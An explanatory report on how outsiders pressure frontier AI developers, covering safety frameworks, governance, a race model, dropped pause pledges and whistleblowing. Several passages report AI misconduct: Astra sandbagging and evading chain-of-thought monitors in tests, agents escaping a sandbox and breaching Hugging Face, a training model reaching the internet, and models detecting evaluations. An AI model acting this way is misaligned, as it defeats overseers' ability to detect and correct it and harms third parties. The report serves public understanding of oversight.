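# Outside pressure on frontier AI developers, and the costs of slowing down

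## Frontier AI developers and the outsiders who can press them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit campaign group, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers those three and six others: Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France.

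Some frontier AI developers describe their own technology as dangerous. In October 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares to the public for the first time, through an initial public offering (IPO). Its prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" without responsible development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the people who judge whether a model is safe enough are mostly employees and directors of the company that built it. External pressure is any action by people outside a developer's management that raises the penalties for unsafe conduct or the rewards for safe conduct.

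### From training to release

To train a model, a developer feeds enormous amounts of text and other data through a program running on thousands of chips, and adjusts the program's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. The developer then trains the model further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage unless the company chooses to tell them. In August 2026, they learned from OpenAI's own announcement that it had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

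The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model, often to write code or run experiments, before the public can. Some models never go beyond this stage. OpenAI's framework covers an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) in purely internal use if it substantially advances the frontier of capability, but OpenAI decides which agents meet that description. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company. An unreleased model can still do damage. In 2026, one of OpenAI's breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

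Outsiders get their fullest view of a model after the developer has decided to release it. At release, customers get access and independent researchers can start testing it themselves. The developer usually also publishes a system card, which reports its tests and safeguards. For major releases, OpenAI has promised to disclose the scope of its testing, the results for each dangerous capability it tracks and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property.

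### The checks inside a company

Most of the internal checks depend on a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They hold that a good framework centers on if-then rules: if a model reaches a given level of risk, safeguards of a given strength must be in place, and if the developer cannot supply them, it should stop.

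OpenAI's version of April 2025 has two such levels for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

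A company can rewrite its own framework. At OpenAI, an internal committee reviews proposed changes and management decides on them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, as its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in it.

That committee is the Safety Advisory Group, which also handles individual models. Staff run automated tests and send the group a report on the model's capabilities. The group either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study. If the model has crossed one, the group examines a second report, on the model's safeguards, and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The same person makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board of directors oversees both and can reverse management's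 decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. In 2024, OpenAI announced that this committee would become independent and named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair.

Anthropic has tried to build a check on itself into its corporate structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and which holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, under which the Trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic has since announced that the Trust's appointees make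 up a majority of the board. Existing trustees select new ones in consultation with Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and would have to act through the directors.

Anthropic's seven co-founders can act as a check on the Trust. They control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They may also be able to block the seat that would give the Trust a majority on the board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-edited news summary, the Trust and the shareholders each elect three directors. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. The commentator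 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust.

Authority is less clear at other developers. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment over executives' objections. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve company frameworks they scored left it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and seven received no marks for internal audit. They scored what companies wrote down, so they may have missed checks that exist in practice. Their study also predates the 2026 revisions.

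The developer writes the system card, and no separate body oversees it. Under OpenAI's framework, the company also decides whether a model warrants outside testing before release.

### Five levers

People outside a developer can act on it through information, reputation, access, law and money.

Information comes first because the other four depend on it. Regulators cannot punish conduct they don't know about, and customers cannot avoid it. The news agency Reuters obtained Anthropic's draft prospectus and published details of it on September 28, 2026, about four weeks before the public filing. Its report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, described the founders' controlling share and Anthropic's warning that its structure could lead to decisions against investors' financial interests.

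Reputation puts pressure on a company through the people it wants to please, above all the researchers it hopes to hire. The Future of Life Institute applies this pressure when it publishes its grades. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, and he calls the result a "Race to the Top". Amodei has a stake in this claim and gives no figures for it.

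Access means letting outsiders directly examine a model or the company's own procedures. Organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, do this work. Embedded evaluators have the deepest form of access. They are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to staff and systems, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Where no law requires access, outsiders can use this form of pressure only if the company agrees.

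The law can compel disclosure and punish breaches. California's legislature passed SB-53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including their approach to internal deployment. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and supplying their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In response to these laws, OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to show how its practices match the Californian and European requirements.

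Investors, lenders and customers can press a developer by withholding money or attaching conditions to it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had lost its confidence. The directors had the formal authority to do so and no duty to increase profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, campaigned for his return along with venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity. He was back five days later. Three of the directors who had dismissed him later left the board, two of them by resigning. The episode is strong evidence that a board's legal power to overrule management can fail when investors and employees oppose the board, but it is weak evidence about safety decisions because the dispute was not over the release of a particular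 model.

### Pressure for speed

These levers don't necessarily push developers towards caution. Investors want a return, and Anthropic has made more than US$500 billion in spending commitments for the coming years, according to a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. To meet those commitments, it needs revenue to grow quickly. Customers tend to follow the better product. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when users disliked several of its models and were impressed by a rival from OpenAI.

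Competition can also weaken existing safeguards. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asks in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* whether American companies will rethink their models' refusals to answer dangerous questions as less restricted Chinese models gain ground. A government that fears a rival's AI more than its own companies' mistakes also has reason to push those companies to move faster. Amodei favours regulation, but he also insists that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first.

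### Four meanings of "slowing down"

Arguments about slowing AI often run together four measures that differ in what they stop and in what they cost.

When a developer delays a release, the public waits for a model that already exists. OpenAI's rule for High models can cause such a delay, because the company must finish the safeguards before it deploys the model. Meanwhile, staff may keep using the model and may be training its successor. Customers lose some months of use, but the company's most advanced capability need not fall behind.

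Delaying a training run postpones the capability itself. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Its rivals were free to continue. A company that delays training alone therefore gives up part of its lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach its current capability.

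Pacing means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without a general halt. Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will pace itself only if the rest of the industry does too. OpenAI has proposed a related scheme, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it.

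A general pause would stop some kind of training or deployment at every frontier developer, for a fixed time or until they met some condition. Amodei rejects it as infeasible and undesirable. He cites the danger from authoritarian states, the benefits people would forgo, and his belief that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

An estimate of what a general pause would cost the economy can't be used to work out the cost of delaying one model's release by a month. A company that delays a launch might also still reject a limit on training.

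### The two claims in dispute

The first claim is that frontier developers need outside checks. Its supporters point out that company leaders have power over the internal ones. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the group that advises him on safety, and Anthropic's founders hold powers that limit those of its Trust. Supporters add that companies' promises have proved easy to change, and the Future of Life Institute reports that four leading developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Opponents say developers know their systems best and have their own reasons to be careful, since they would lose customers, staff and public trust after an accident.

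The second claim is that delay does more harm than good. On this view, each month of waiting postpones medical and economic benefits and gives an advantage to competitors who may be less careful, while the extra time does little for safety. Those who disagree expect safety researchers to use the time well, and think some possible harms are too large or too permanent to risk to get the benefits sooner.

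A person can accept both claims or neither. Amodei accepts part of each. He asks for laws that would bind his own company and slow the whole industry, but he opposes a pause.

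## Why safety work and company promises fall behind

The case for outside checks rests partly on the claim that developers make AI models more capable faster than they learn to make them safe. Some company leaders agree. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that safety work was falling behind and that the gap was widening, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But his company and its rivals have kept building stronger models.

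### Signs of a gap, and signs against it

Researchers can measure capability fairly directly. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but growth remained steep. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimate that such horizons are doubling about every four months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

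The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024 it has risen at a roughly steady rate of about 14 points a year.

No widely used index tracks safety work in the same way, so people who say that safety lags are comparing a measurement with a judgement and have to argue from particular signs.

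One sign that safety work is falling behind is that some tests can no longer reliably measure new models. In 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of 16 hours or more, and warned that its measurements are unreliable beyond that length. Anthropic's tests for dangerous knowledge of biology could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, according to the company's account in TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). A rule that requires stronger safeguards above some threshold is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

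Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models also detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. He contrasts them with the software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps its workings secret, but a court could solve that problem by ordering disclosure. Disclosure isn't enough for frontier models, because an inspector with full access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) may still see only its test behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities.

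Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other programs to scan it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage they had requested. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra can do so, but not that it is inclined to.

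The overview also contains some of the best evidence of progress. OpenAI found Astra much harder than Sol to trick into breaking its rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that departs from what developers and users intend. But OpenAI ran these tests itself. The number of flags also depends on what the monitor can detect, and Astra is better than Sol at keeping its reasoning out of view.

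OpenAI has also tested its newer monitoring on an old failure, the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents escaped from a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) and then attacked Hugging Face's systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. This success is less impressive because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test. A real incident in September was a fairer test. Containment failed again when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet, but the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

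Anthropic met one of its safety goals early. It had planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to at least match all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings on its biological filters.

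The gap would grow fastest if AI systems took over the work of building their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace, though it said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development. That finding may no longer hold. Anthropic has since activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a November Financial Times report.

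Safety methods are improving, in at least one case ahead of plan. The lag is clearest in testing, which is becoming a less reliable way for developers to find out whether their newest models are safe. This matters for companies' safety promises, because most of them depend on test results.

### A simple model of the race

Competition helps explain why a company that believes the gap exists might continue anyway. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known formal account in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses how careful to be, knowing that care slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance that its system avoids disaster. They found that adding teams can raise the danger, as can greater enmity, which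 is how much each team minds another's victory. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

The version below is simpler than theirs and serves only as an illustration. Two firms each choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the firm's system is safe if it wins. Firm 1 wins with probability

1/2 + k(s₂ − s₁)

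so equally careful firms have equal chances, and k measures how much ground a firm loses by being more careful than its rival. A firm values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a firm gets nothing out of a rival's safe win and minds losing as much as it minds disaster.

Suppose the firms are equally careful and firm 1 considers a little more safety. It has a half chance of winning, so the extra safety is worth 1/2 to it per unit. Against that, it loses k of its chance of winning, and each unit of that chance was worth s. The lost chance goes to its rival, whose safe win firm 1 values at s(1 − e). The net loss is therefore k × e × s. Firm 1 stops adding safety when gain and loss are equal, which gives

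s = 1/(2ke)

with a ceiling of 1. If k and e are both 1, each firm chooses s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Neither firm wants this outcome. If both chose full safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But firm 1 could then cut its safety to 0.75, which would raise its chance of winning to 0.75 and its expected payoff to 0.5625. Firm 2's best reply would be to cut its safety to 0.625, firm 1 would then cut to 0.5625, and so on towards 0.5, where each firm expects only 0.25. At that point, a firm that raises its safety alone lowers its own expected payoff.

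External pressure enters as a penalty, f(1 − s), which a firm pays whether it wins or loses and which shrinks to nothing at full safety. The penalty makes each unit of safety worth an extra f, so the firms settle at

s = (1/2 + f)/(ke)

again with a ceiling of 1. With f = 0.25 and k and e still at 1, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Each firm's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.31, even after it has paid the penalty. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a law that punishes carelessness in every firm, its own included.

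A penalty on firm 1 alone works less well. Both firms become somewhat more careful, but firm 1's chance of winning falls to 42%. Its expected payoff falls to 0.19, while its rival's rises to 0.34.

| Case | Firm 1's safety | Firm 2's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (k = 1, e = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Care costs twice as much ground (k = 2, e = 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
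| Half the enmity (k = 1, e = 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Penalty of f = 0.25 on both firms (k = 1, e = 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Penalty of f = 0.25 on firm 1 only (k = 1, e = 1) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 38% |

These values of k, e and f are invented, so the percentages are not estimates of the real chance of disaster. The model has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release a series of AI models, share a market and can learn from small accidents. It assumes that taking more care always slows a firm down, although a business customer may prefer the more dependable product. It also assumes that each firm knows its own risk, but a firm with poor tests may think it is safer than it is and take even less care. The firms' calculations leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, which is outsiders' main reason to step in.

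The penalty term also depends on outsiders being able to observe s. If models behave better in tests than in use, a regulator or journalist sees a better value of s than the true one, and the penalty does not reflect the true value.

Even so, developers describe the trade-off that k stands for. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary. One developer's decision can also lower the standard for the rest. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety experts on Astra's design, which uses a technique called looped Transformers. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo,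 a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

### The race to the top

Amodei concedes that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but he argues that a company can counteract it by setting an example that competition pushes rivals to follow. Besides the messages that Anthropic's recruits carry to the companies they turned down, he cites published safety techniques, which rivals can adopt, and detailed public risk reports, which help society oversee the whole industry. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

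In the model's terms, he is saying that k is smaller than it looks. If engineers and customers favour careful companies, a company loses less ground by being careful, and care might even help it win.

Some events fit his account. According to TuttoTech, Anthropic says its safety framework helped push OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would have them too. Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz relays some of his examples in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and agrees that they were costly. They include very strict filters on biology and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

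Amodei himself notes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says the strategy still works for a company that is behind, but less well. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has collected evidence of a stricter view inside the company, including the comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research.

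In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practice. He considers this a bad trade-off if even the safest practice on offer falls well short of what the technology requires. He also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which would mislead the companies they turned down about what matters to applicants.

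Each account could be right about a different kind of conduct. Publishing a framework does little to reduce a company's lead, so example and reputation may be enough to spread the practice. But stopping work on a model can reduce that lead a great deal, and the race model predicts that companies will be reluctant to do it alone.

### Promises to stop

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as stating that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful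 models" if safety procedures fall behind.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Under the new policy, the company would not stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

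Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish more. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are meant to describe the overall danger from its models, with some outside review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, adds that executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto large advances in capability at certain points. He counts these vetoes among the few commitments that matter. But he points out that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so outsiders have to rely on trust.

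The main reason Anthropic gave, according to GovAI, was a collective action problem, in which the level of risk depends on what every frontier developer does and a company that slows down alone falls behind. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that a halt by Anthropic could make the world less safe by letting developers with weaker protections set the pace. The company also cited the unclear results of its biology tests and a political climate in the United States that favoured growth over regulation. It had hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform laws, and said this had happened only in part.

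Kaplan's argument follows the race model, in which a firm that drops out lets a less careful rival win. The argument is persuasive if the rivals are in fact less careful and close behind. But Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the promise, and a promise to stop matters most when the company has strong reasons to continue.

Critics and defenders disagree about how firm the promise ever was. A supporter of the change argues in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and notes that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. In a discussion of the post, one reader responded by quoting an earlier essay on such commitments. The essay spoke of delaying deployment or development "if needed" and, in that passage, made no exception for cases where rivals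 carried on. Elsewhere, it warned that voluntary commitments might prove too hard to enforce across the industry.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz says people had relied on Anthropic's old commitments when making important decisions. But he gives the company credit for abandoning them openly rather than silently breaking them later.

OpenAI had earlier made its promises conditional on its rivals' conduct, though more narrowly. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The same update removed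 persuasion from the framework and left the risk of AI-driven political manipulation to other company policies.

OpenAI's framework did affect its conduct in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that early tests of Astra left the company unable to rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By the time it released Astra in September, OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical but judged its strengthened protections adequate. The company was already rewriting the framework by then and explained that much of the document dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal.

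The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts". Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that its panel shares those concerns. The companies' documents support the reviewers' view of Anthropic and, to a lesser degree, of OpenAI, whose 2025 framework still included a commitment to halt development at the Critical level.

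### Two attempts to score the promises

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. No law required the companies to keep them, and the government set up no way to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked independently. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and searched for evidence the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers separately judged each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

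The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments.

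Performance varied sharply from one commitment to another. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on securing their model weights, which a thief could use to run the model. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores it describes. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because many of them make no such products and passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

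A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise. The company might have kept it without publishing any evidence, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish. Some secrecy about how companies protect model weights is also sensible. The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because a company might have done the same work without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, state what evidence would prove that the goal was met, and require companies to report on it.

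Stelling and colleagues assessed company promises in a December 2025 study, which scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

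AI companies may score low against aviation's standards as much because AI risk management is young as because they lack will. To allow for this, Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve companies. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best available practices would score 75%, even though rules about who decides and who checks don't require a scientific breakthrough.

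The frameworks were weakest where outsiders most need them to be firm. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable test. Most used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when discussing whether to pause development. Several measured their risk against what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them.

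Anthropic scored 80% in one study and 34% in the other, but the two results are compatible. The White House commitments were vague enough that companies often earned the point for taking constructive steps, while the later study measured whether a company had committed itself to anything precise.

Karnofsky (2024) makes a respectable case for loose promises in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argues that conventional research on AI risk could take decades to mature. In the meantime, he thinks companies should develop their frameworks as they develop their products, by releasing an early version, finding the faults and improving it. On this view, critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about whether companies keep revising their frameworks and settle the questions they have left open.

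Stelling and colleagues, writing as critics, similarly conclude that current frameworks work better for a company's own learning than for holding it to account. A framework can do both only if the company that wrote it can't loosen it at will when a threshold gets close. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, using only his own ratings, and ranked developers' voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design. He included them because they are what actually governs the most capable systems.

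## Journalists, whistleblowers and the release of inside information

Safety frameworks and system cards contain what a company has chosen to publish. Other information from inside the company becomes public only if someone who has it passes it on.

### From a secret to a cost

First, an insider or a victim learns something. For example, an employee sees a worrying test result, or a firm finds that an AI agent has broken into its systems. The insider or victim then tells a reporter or an official, who checks the story and publishes it. Finally, the AI developer suffers for it, for example by losing recruits or facing a government inquiry.

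The process can stop at the first step because few people are in a position to know. During internal deployment, the only witnesses may be employees. A victim may not notice an intrusion.

Employees with inside information have often promised to keep quiet. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to disclose company information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Many also hold shares or similar stakes in the company, which can be worth far more than their salary. Trade-secret law is another obstacle. Since 2016, US federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but it does not protect those who take the same secret to a newspaper.

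Checking the story can also be difficult. A reporter can read a contract, but a claim that a company rushed a model's safety tests is much harder to confirm. The reporter needs the test records or a second witness, and enough technical knowledge to judge either. The company holds the records and can deny the claim.

Even an accurate story may do the company little harm if the people it depends on don't care. The best-documented success so far, at OpenAI in 2024, involved an issue that mattered a great deal to the company's staff.

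### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Vox published an article by Kelsey Piper about the papers OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her account. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that it existed was a violation, so it was risky for anyone who had signed it to tell a reporter about it. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned.

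Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. The opinion article *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

A day after the story appeared, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. The following week, Vox published a second story based on leaked documents. According to Gizmodo, the documents showed that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity.

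OpenAI then told Piper that it was contacting former employees to assure them that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that everyone received this message, because anyone still bound by an agreement could not safely complain.

Publicity changed OpenAI's conduct within about a week, but the circumstances were unusually favorable to a reporter. The evidence was a set of contracts that Piper could read herself. The clause threatened OpenAI's own researchers, whom the company could not easily replace. OpenAI also had to give up only a threat that it claimed never to have used, a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

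In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that they believed in the technology's benefits but saw risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

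The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
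- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

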